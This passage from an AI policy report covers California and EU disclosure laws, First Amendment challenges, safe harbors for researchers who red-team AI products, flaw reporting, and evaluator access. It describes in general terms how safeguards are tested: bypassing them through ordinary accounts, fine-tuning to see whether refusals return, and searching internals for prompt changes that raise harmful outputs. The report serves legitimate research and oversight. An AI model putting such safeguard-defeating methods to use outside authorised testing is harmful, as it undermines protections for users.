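SB 53 and AB 2013 specify which topics developers must cover but don't set a common format. That suits laws covering very different systems, but it also makes it easy to give vague answers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, AB 2013 is partly meant to let people compare competing systems. That will be hard if one company describes its data in three sentences and another in thirty pages.

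The EU's templates make comparison easier. Because the training summary follows a template, Blankvoort and colleagues could break it into 242 checks and apply the same ones to every provider. But a company has little reason to report anything that has no field in the template, and the EU's energy fields leave out location. Numbers such as megawatt-hours and hourly pay belong in fixed fields with fixed units. An explanation of how a company tested for bias needs free text as well, because two tests with the same name can measure different things.

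California hasn't settled how much detail it wants even on catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks and the range of companies the law should cover as open design choices.

### Which developers should report?

A computing threshold makes some sense for catastrophic risk if the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, but it is poorly suited to social impacts. A small model that screens job applicants can do more damage through bias than a huge one that few people use. Models for languages with little training data are also among those that outsiders examine least. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to match a policy's goal, and mention the number of users as an alternative to computation. The number of users would be a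 better trigger for reporting on bias, privacy and unequal performance.

Environmental impact is the dimension most closely tied to computation, but 10^26 operations is a high threshold even for this purpose. If a chip draws 700 watts and completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, the 1,000-megawatt-hour run in the carbon example would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is a fiftieth of California's threshold, so an energy clause added to SB 53 would not cover it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes.

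The case for thresholds is that paperwork costs a small company proportionally more. The law could exempt small developers or require less detail from them. The EU's training summary does the latter. Small and medium-sized firms complete the same template as larger ones but list only the top 5% of scraped domains, or the top 1,000. A labor disclosure could similarly require all companies to report headcount and pay, but only large ones to break them down by contractor.

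### Once or repeatedly?

Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a model. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and AB 2013 also applies anew with each substantial modification. Signatories of the EU code must keep their documentation current and retain old versions for ten years after a model reaches the market. New York will require large developers to renew a separate statement every two years, but that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

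A report at release is enough for training energy, which doesn't change afterward unless the company trains the model further. But it misses the energy used to run the model. If people send a model 100 million requests a day and each takes 0.3 watt-hours, the model uses 30 megawatt-hours a day. In just over a month, that exceeds the 1,000 megawatt-hours it took to train. Labor conditions also change, as companies switch contractors or move work to another country. Companies should therefore report running energy and labor conditions every year, whether or not they have released anything new.

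Mandates that tie reports to releases also need a clear rule for what counts as a new version. Under SB 53, large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require another report, so a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks has considerable say in how often it reports. Fixed annual reporting dates would remove that discretion.

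## Would disclosure mandates survive in court and be obeyed?

American courts will probably accept laws that make AI developers report facts about their own operations, such as how much electricity they buy. They are much less likely to accept laws that make a company assess its own bias or its effects on society. Disclosure laws may also fail to produce useful answers. The summaries that OpenAI and xAI published under California's training-data law, for example, are very broad.

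### Which free-speech test applies?

A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests courts choose among, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
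|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Some laws survive |
| Strict scrutiny | Other speech whose content the government dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive |

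Commercial speech is speech tied to a sale, such as advertising, but courts disagree about how far the category extends. They used to review most factual business disclosures under the lenient *Zauderer* test. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial subject, and struck down the law. Companies can now argue that even a true statement is too controversial for *Zauderer*. Courts upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation in 2019 but have blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

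The most worrying precedent for social-impact reporting is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation under categories the state had chosen, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. A lower court had allowed the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals judges ruled that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, though they suggested that California could still make companies publish their existing policies.

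A law that made AI developers explain how their models handle racism would look a lot like the one the court blocked. Requiring them to publish the results of bias tests they have already run would be safer. But a company could then avoid embarrassment by running no tests. Requiring it to say so would reduce that temptation.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the summaries the law requires are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. A customer might want to know, for example,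 whether a model was trained on medical data. He thought the summaries might be factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer*, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used the *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising.

California's victory was narrow. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning later, if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required too much. He also rejected xAI's claim that California was trying to root out biased training data. As Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, he emphasized that AB 2013 requires no disclosures about bias. A mandate that required them would lack this defense.

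The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). California's law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a ruling for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

xAI argues that the only interest California put forward in the lower court was "consumer curiosity", which cannot justify compelled speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replies that the summaries are product facts that help people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The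 question is a fair one, because AB 2013's list of twelve topics is open-ended. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University offers a possible limit in its brief, which it summarizes in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026): courts should review laws that supply accurate product information leniently, but still ask whether they place an undue burden on the company's speech.

A broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer, expects the courts to favor California. His organization filed a brief supporting the state, but Bernal's ruling gives his prediction some support. Rashkovich also warns that if companies keep asking for injunctions, transparency laws could go in and out of force unpredictably.

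### What the climate ruling means for energy and labor

The best guide to environmental disclosure is a Ninth Circuit ruling of November 9, 2026, on two California climate laws. The first, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report three categories of greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 is emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 is emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys, and Scope 3 is emissions from the rest of its value chain, such as its suppliers.

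The judges found the Scope 1 and 2 requirements likely lawful. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated the figures as commercial speech because the figures are facts about the company's own operations and matter to investors. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies finding that such mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. The Scope 3 requirement probably fails. The judges applied strict scrutiny to it because it concerns other companies' conduct. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports their findings that companies would have to depend on suppliers' data or industry averages, and that California had no relevant evidence that such reports reduce emissions.

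If an AI developer owns its data centers, the electricity they use falls under Scope 2, so a duty to report it looks fairly safe. Emissions from making the chips fall under Scope 3, and emissions from computing rented from a cloud company probably do too. For rented computing, a legislature could avoid Scope 3 reporting by requiring the cloud company to report the electricity and the developer to report how many chips it used and for how long, so that each reports on its own operations. SB 253 should already cover the largest developers, whose first reports were due on November 10, but a company-wide total doesn't show how much energy any one model used.

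Labor disclosures are harder to classify. A developer's payments to a contractor, and the pay and psychological support that the contract requires for workers, are facts about the developer's own business. The wages workers actually receive depend partly on the contractor's conduct, so they look more like Scope 3 emissions. A law could avoid that problem by requiring contractors, at least those within the state's jurisdiction, to report wages themselves. A developer might also find it easier to get an accurate figure from one contractor than from a long chain of suppliers, which would weaken the court's objection.

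The ruling also shows that states need evidence that disclosure works. California argued that its climate law would prevent misleading green advertising, but the judges found no proof that companies routinely misled people. Legislators who want AI energy reports face a similar problem, because the survey by Reuel and colleagues shows that the information is missing but not that customers or investors would act on it.

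The decision is preliminary, and the panel was divided. The lower court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, California could lose the emissions reports that the appeals court accepted. An AI law that required both energy figures and bias assessments would run the same risk unless it clearly allowed each part to stand without the others.

### Trade secrets

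xAI's complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that forcing it to reveal its datasets amounts to taking its property without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could tell competitors what data to collect.

Trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution, so a company could claim that a disclosure mandate takes its property. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), such a claim depends on whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality under the laws in force when it developed the information. California's AB 2013 covers systems released as early as 2022, two years before the state enacted it, so companies may have built some of them without warning that they would have to disclose anything.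 A law limited to future models would largely remove this argument.

xAI also has to identify a real secret that the law would expose. Bernal criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. California argues that the law asks only for high-level descriptions. This is a strong answer as long as the state accepts broad summaries, but if it started to demand the names and sizes of individual datasets, xAI's argument would improve.

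Redaction can protect sensitive details without hiding everything else. A developer might remove the name of a licensed dataset but leave its language and approximate size. But the company first decides what is secret, so a regulator needs to see the original and be able to reject excessive redactions. Like Bernal, the regulator should expect the company to explain what the secret is and how disclosure would harm it.

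Filing only with the regulator offers more protection but loses one of the main legal arguments for disclosure. Bernal accepted AB 2013 as commercial speech because the summaries inform people who are choosing an AI product, which a confidential file doesn't do. The state would need to defend the filing duty on other grounds, such as an inspector's need for the information. This is another reason to prefer a public report with limited redactions and a full copy for the regulator.

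### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws. The president can't do so by executive order, but he can press Congress to act and have the Justice Department challenge the laws in court. President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, did both. It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, including any whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment.

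On March 20, 2026, the administration released the legislative recommendations that the order called for. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI development or contradict its national AI strategy, according to Mayer Brown's summary on Mondaq (2026). The preemption would not cover general laws that protect consumers or children or prevent fraud, even when states apply them to AI companies.

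Disclosure laws could fall on either side of that line. AB 2013 concerns how companies develop models, but California defends it as a way to inform consumers. SB 53 would be harder to defend that way because it deals with how companies manage catastrophic risks during development. A duty to tell customers how much less accurate a product is in Swahili would be easier to defend as consumer protection than either law.

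Congress had not enacted the plan by August 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on August 3, shows only one enacted law, a 2025 act against nonconsensual sexual images. A bipartisan House group has also proposed its own disclosure mandate, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules for disclosing where developers get training data, how they train models and whether they collect data from users. Sokhansanj and Arnold mention nothing in the bill about energy or labor, so those gaps would remain if it replaced the state laws.

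### The politics of bias and climate

Reporting on bias and climate faces more political opposition than reporting on the other social impacts. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that by May 2026, xAI and the Justice Department were both challenging Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination by automated systems. Interviews with developers by Reuel and colleagues suggest that some companies responded to this opposition by saying less about bias.

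National and state business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, sued to block the climate disclosure laws that California Governor Newsom signed in 2023. Opponents said the laws would impose massive costs, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026).

Political controversy can make a mandate harder to defend in court because the *Zauderer* test applies only to uncontroversial facts. But the November ruling also depended on what exactly each law required. The second climate law, SB 261, required companies to report how climate change might affect their finances. The judges found it likely unconstitutional because it made companies predict future laws and make value-laden judgments on a contested subject. They accepted the Scope 1 and 2 reports, which concerned the same contested subject but only required companies to state what they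 had emitted.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. This is easy to do for unequal performance, since a developer can report error rates by language or accent without calling the difference unfair. It is harder for bias. A developer can report how often a model links each occupation with men or women, but a court could decide that the choice of test already reflects a political view.

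### Do developers comply?

Without a legal duty, companies' transparency has risen and fallen. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores major developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

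The fall is partly due to the harder indicators and new companies that the index added in 2025. Much of the earlier rise came from information that companies released at the researchers' request. Still, IBM's score suggests that extensive disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models, so a voluntary system seems weakest in several of the areas where outsiders most need the developer's records.

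There is little evidence so far on compliance with AB 2013. Popular AI, a newsletter, examined the summaries from OpenAI and xAI and found that both describe their data in broad groups. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and lists public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says collection began around 2018. An evaluator can't learn from this whether a particular dataset went into a particular model, or how much of the text was in a language such as Swahili. Two companies are too few to estimate a compliance rate, and courts have not settled how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

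Enforcement of AB 2013 is also uncertain, because the law sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

The Carnegie report of November 2026 describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" policy, under which companies design their own ways of managing risk and publish the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues write that, after the law's first year, California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Several of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency services office, so the group has ties to both the companies and the state.

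In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries in the EU, none from a major provider. Enforcement had not yet begun, so this finding shows only how companies behaved when they faced no fines.

### Why companies give vague answers, and what might change that

A company has good reasons to answer a disclosure question vaguely. A specific answer can help competitors or give a copyright owner evidence for a lawsuit, and a regulator can prove it false. A vague answer such as "publicly available internet data" carries few of these risks. If the law requires only a high-level summary and penalties are unlikely, a cautious lawyer will recommend the shortest answer that plausibly qualifies.

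Under the First Amendment test in *Central Hudson*, a state may lose if its law requires so much detail that it is more extensive than necessary. But a law that produces summaries too vague for any customer to use doesn't directly advance the state's interest. AB 2013 could be vulnerable on both grounds. A short list of precise facts, such as the languages in the data with their approximate shares, would be easier to defend than a long essay about data practices.

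Templates would help with definitions as well as format. xAI complained that AB 2013 leaves "dataset" and "data point" undefined and seems to treat "training" and "development" data differently. Bernal was not persuaded that the law was too vague to enforce, though he left open the question about training and development data. A form that defined the terms and units would settle most of these arguments and stop companies from choosing whichever reading reveals least. It could also require a reason for every blank field.

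Penalties have to be large enough to affect whether a company complies. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. Officials also have to be willing to reject an inadequate disclosure. If companies can decide for themselves whether they have done enough, a higher maximum fine will change little. A similar reliance on companies' own judgment has weakened New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software.

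Outsiders can check some disclosures themselves. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief supporting AB 2013, in which AI researchers and two nonprofit groups warned that undisclosed training data can hide personal information and benchmark contamination (test questions the model has already seen). If a company names its sources, evaluators can search them for test questions and discount the affected scores. They can also prompt the model for distinctive passages from a dataset missing from the company's summary. If the model recites them at length, the summary may be incomplete, although the model could have learned them from another source. If it doesn't recite them, the dataset may still have been used, because models memorize only part of their training data. Prompting cannot verify a wage figure, so inspectors would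 need to compare it with the contractor's payroll and interview the workers.

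## How can outside researchers test AI products without being banned or sued?

Most outside researchers test AI products through an ordinary account, which the developer can close. They would be safer if developers offered a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests in good faith. By late 2026 some companies had made partial promises, mostly for security research, but American law still gave little protection to people testing for bias or toxicity. The European Union has instead given approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest online services. From January 2027 that right will cover ChatGPT's search function.

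### What researchers risk

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid users to bypass the model's safeguards or make it produce hate speech. Some tests for sensitive content try to do just that. A researcher who asks for salary advice under different names probably breaks no rule, but an automated filter could still flag thousands of near-identical requests as abuse.

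*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation. He had co-written an article about the image generator's "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and Midjourney also bans credit cards and email addresses, which makes it hard to open a new account.

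This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it can't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. Some who went ahead chose milder subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. Others preferred models they could download, because testing those doesn't require an account that a company could suspend. That may be another reason, besides popularity, why Llama models are among the most tested in the survey by Reuel and colleagues.

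Researchers also worry about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unsettled how these laws apply to someone who only uses prompts to get a chatbot to break its rules.

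The legal risk is less well documented than the suspensions. Most of the legal threats Longpre and colleagues cite were against conventional security researchers. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Small research groups may be unwilling to risk a lawsuit over whether such tests are hacking.

### Two promises from developers

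Longpre and colleagues ask developers for a legal safe harbor and a technical one. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the computer-fraud law, bring no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would state that the research was done in good faith.

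The company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, which would let a company withdraw protection from a researcher who embarrassed it. A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors. Some tests may be crimes, such as making an image generator produce illegal pictures. For these, the paper recommends government guidance or, where appropriate, legislation.

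A developer that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, so the technical safe harbor deals with suspensions. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access to the model through the organization's own keys. The developer could trace any misuse to the organization, which would be responsible for it. Meta has given researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Alternatively, an appeals process with published criteria could restore accounts that a company had wrongly suspended.

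It would make sense for developers to offer both advance approval and appeals. Advance approval prevents interruptions, but it would do little for an artist like Southen unless some organization agreed to vouch for him. Appeals are open to everyone but may be resolved too late. If the developer updates the model while a researcher is locked out, the second half of the study may no longer be comparable with the first.

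In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If a test exposed other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete every copy. That rule suits a hacker who stumbles on a customer database, but applied strictly, it would end a memorization study as soon as the model produced a real address. The evaluator could not then estimate how often the model leaks addresses. A version for social-impact research could let the test continue if the evaluator recorded only whether each answer matched a real address.

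### Could misuse hide behind research?

The main objection to a safe harbor is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, which can be judged afterward. Someone who breaks the law, harms other users or keeps a dangerous flaw secret would lose the protection, and developers would still have to prevent misuse.

This works well for lawsuits, since courts decide those after the fact anyway, but less well for suspensions. A company has to decide quickly whether to block an account that seems to be trying to extract instructions for a weapon, and the paper concedes that telling researchers from malicious users is the hard part of a technical safe harbor.

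The risk of misuse depends heavily on the test. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that a chatbot offers lower salaries to women, but could use a reliable method for removing a model's safeguards. Developers could therefore protect researchers who test for bias and unequal performance without requiring advance approval, but require it for tests designed to defeat safeguards. Some toxicity tests are designed to do this, so some social-impact research would still need approval.

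### What happens to a biased-output finding

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. At the workshop that Stanford HAI described, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it wasn't clear whom to tell when a flaw affects both a model's developer and the companies that build on the model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes a standard report form, a disclosure program at each developer, and a center that passes reports to every affected company.

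Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to screen 2,000 job applications twice, changing only the applicants' names. The chatbot recommends interviews for 62% of the applications under one set of names and 51% under the other. She finds a similar gap in a second developer's model, and she knows several hiring products use the first developer's model.

A researcher who finds bias in an AI product currently has to find the right reporting forms and fill in each one separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Many companies' reward programs for finding flaws focus on security and exclude bias, so her report might not qualify.

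FLARE-AI introduces an open-source reporting tool of the same name, which shows how the 2025 proposal could work. The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Our researcher answers no to all three, so her finding counts as a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. If she knew of an applicant whom an employer had rejected because of the model, she would report a real-world incident instead.

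She then names the model and its version, and says whether she used the website, a direct connection or another company's product. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need these details but that most forms don't ask for all of them. She also attaches her prompts and both interview rates. A single biased answer would prove little, because the model might answer differently next time.

The form also has a field for the policy the model has violated. The paper defines a flaw as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy. If neither developer has published a rule about fairness in hiring, they could accept her figures but deny that the gap is a flaw.

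The tool can send her report to both developers, public incident databases and organizations that coordinate responses to security flaws. She chooses the recipients, and the tool doesn't store the report centrally. The companies that sell the hiring products also need to know about the problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organizations subscribe to tags, such as a model's name, and receive every report that carries them. Those companies could then learn of the problem even if the researcher had never heard of them.

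Each developer's disclosure program would next try to reproduce the result and reply. If a developer disputed the result, an independent panel could decide. The organizers of a public testing event at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference used such a panel and required reports to be statistically valid. If a developer said it had fixed the model, the researcher should repeat the test with new names, since the fix might work only for the old ones.

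Finally, the researcher publishes her results. In computer security, the usual 90-day delay gives a company time to repair a flaw before criminals can exploit it. This reason is much weaker for bias, because secrecy mainly keeps employers and applicants from learning about the problem. A shorter delay would be enough if it gave the developer time to point out mistakes in her findings. The developer should not be able to extend the delay, because the evaluation would then no longer be independent.

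OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed to FLARE-AI's design, and several organizations have agreed to receive its reports. But the tool can't make a company respond, and Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also consulted mostly North American and European organizations, so the form may miss problems that matter elsewhere.

### What companies and American law protect

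After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", but didn't fully specify what this covers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The statement exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and rules out legal action against it. It binds only the companies that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control. It also covers only research reported to the company while its program is active, so a researcher who went straight to a newspaper could lose the protection.

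Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to support an exemption from section 1201 for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the office's recommendation. The office refused the request in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, attributed the researchers' problems to companies' control over their platforms, not to section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had supported the researchers.

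The refusal helped researchers who only type prompts, because section 1201 is less of a threat to them if the obstacle is a company's terms of service. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research for purposes other than security. A bias researcher could therefore be liable for using a technique that a security researcher may use lawfully. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

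The Justice Department's policy has a similar gap. Since 2022 the department has declined to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, CyberScoop reports, but the policy wasn't written for bias tests and doesn't stop private lawsuits. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the Stanford HAI workshop that legal protections need to cover bias, discrimination and toxicity explicitly. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act includes such protections, although Bommasani and colleagues had supported safe harbors for outside evaluators.

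### A legal right to data in Europe

A company's promise may not be enough, because the company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes expensive or embarrassing. For example, Twitter, now X, ended free research access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to some data. There are now 28 such services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on a service. Before they can get internal data, a national regulator must confirm that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests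 and can protect the data. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce them.

The European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules on August 31, 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the reason was ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Once OpenAI's duties begin, researchers could ask for similar data about the sources ChatGPT cites.

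Bias research should qualify too, since *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) lists non-discrimination among the concerns that count as systemic risks. Internal data could show how a service treats its actual users, which invented prompts can't. But the right is much less likely to cover research on data labelers' pay or the electricity used in training, because neither fits easily in the Act's list of risks.

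It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the right covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission hasn't designated the chat function separately. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymized datasets that they have defined in advance. A researcher comparing answers in two dialects would need the answers themselves rather than a table of averages. Article 40 is not a safe harbor, so a researcher who bypasses ChatGPT's safeguards still needs OpenAI's permission or tolerance.

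The Commission has enforced researchers' right to data, but slowly. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover or accept binding commitments instead (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to obtain. That December, after a two-year investigation, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. A separate case against Meta, over scam advertisements, opened in April 2024 and had only reached preliminary findings by December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Social networks change gradually enough for a delayed study to be useful, but an AI company may have replaced the model by the time researchers get their data.

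## How much access to a company's systems do evaluators need?

How much access evaluators need depends on what they want to measure. They can show that a chatbot answers worse in Swahili than in English using an ordinary account, but they could not learn what its data labelers earn even from a complete copy of the model. In 2026, several AI companies gave a few chosen evaluators wider access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. Most of these evaluations concern catastrophic risk, and the companies still control much of what the public learns from them.

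### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, by Casper and colleagues, makes the best-known argument for deeper access. It distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access shows an evaluator only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box access covers its internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers information such as training data, documentation and internal test results. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests alone can miss failures and reveal little about their causes.

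Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model treats job applicants differently because of their names. With an account, she can submit one application 1,000 times under each of two names. If the model recommends an interview about half the time, chance alone could produce a gap of around four percentage points between the names. Some services report the probability of each possible next word. If the answer is a single "yes" or "no", she can compare the probability of "yes" under each name and detect a much smaller gap.

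The evaluator still can't tell which part of the product causes the gap. A commercial chatbot often combines a model with hidden instructions and a filter that blocks some replies. The filter might remove most of the chatbot's toxic text, but another company might build on the same model without a filter. The evaluator needs access to the model by itself to find out how that company's product might behave.

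Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can show whether the developer removed a behavior or only suppressed it. If a model refuses to give a private person's address, the evaluator can fine-tune a copy on text that makes it less likely to refuse but contains no addresses. If the copy then gives the right address, the new examples can't have supplied it. Results on bias are harder to interpret, because the new examples may introduce a stereotype.

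Access to internals means access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the intermediate values it calculates for each input. The evaluator can look for a pattern in those values that tracks an applicant's apparent ethnicity. Finding one doesn't prove the model uses it, so she changes the pattern and runs the application again. If the recommendation changes too, the model probably uses the pattern. She can also calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful reply more likely, which is usually faster than guessing.

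Anyone can do all of this with a model whose weights are public, such as Llama or Gemma. But the download doesn't include the training data, the electricity records or the contracts with labeling firms. The company has to provide those, and its staff often have to explain them. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

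The table shows what each kind of access adds for the seven dimensions of social impact.

| Dimension | With an ordinary account | With further access |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Whether answers change with the social group in the prompt | Internals: whether the model relies on a person's apparent group |
| Sensitive content | How often the product gives toxic replies | Fine-tuning: how easily toxic replies return after safety training |
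| Unequal performance | Scores for each language or group | Training data: how much text each language had |
| Privacy | Some leaked personal details | Training data: whether a leaked detail is real or a guess |
| Environmental impact | Almost nothing for a closed model | Records: electricity used and where |
| Financial cost | Prices charged to users | Records: spending on chips, staff and failed runs |
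| Labor | Nothing | Contracts, payrolls and interviews with workers |

The weights are of little or no help for the last three dimensions. An accountant could learn more from the company's invoices without ever having used the model. Evaluators should therefore ask for the access their question requires rather than for "more access" in general. This also gives the company less to protect.

### How to protect trade secrets

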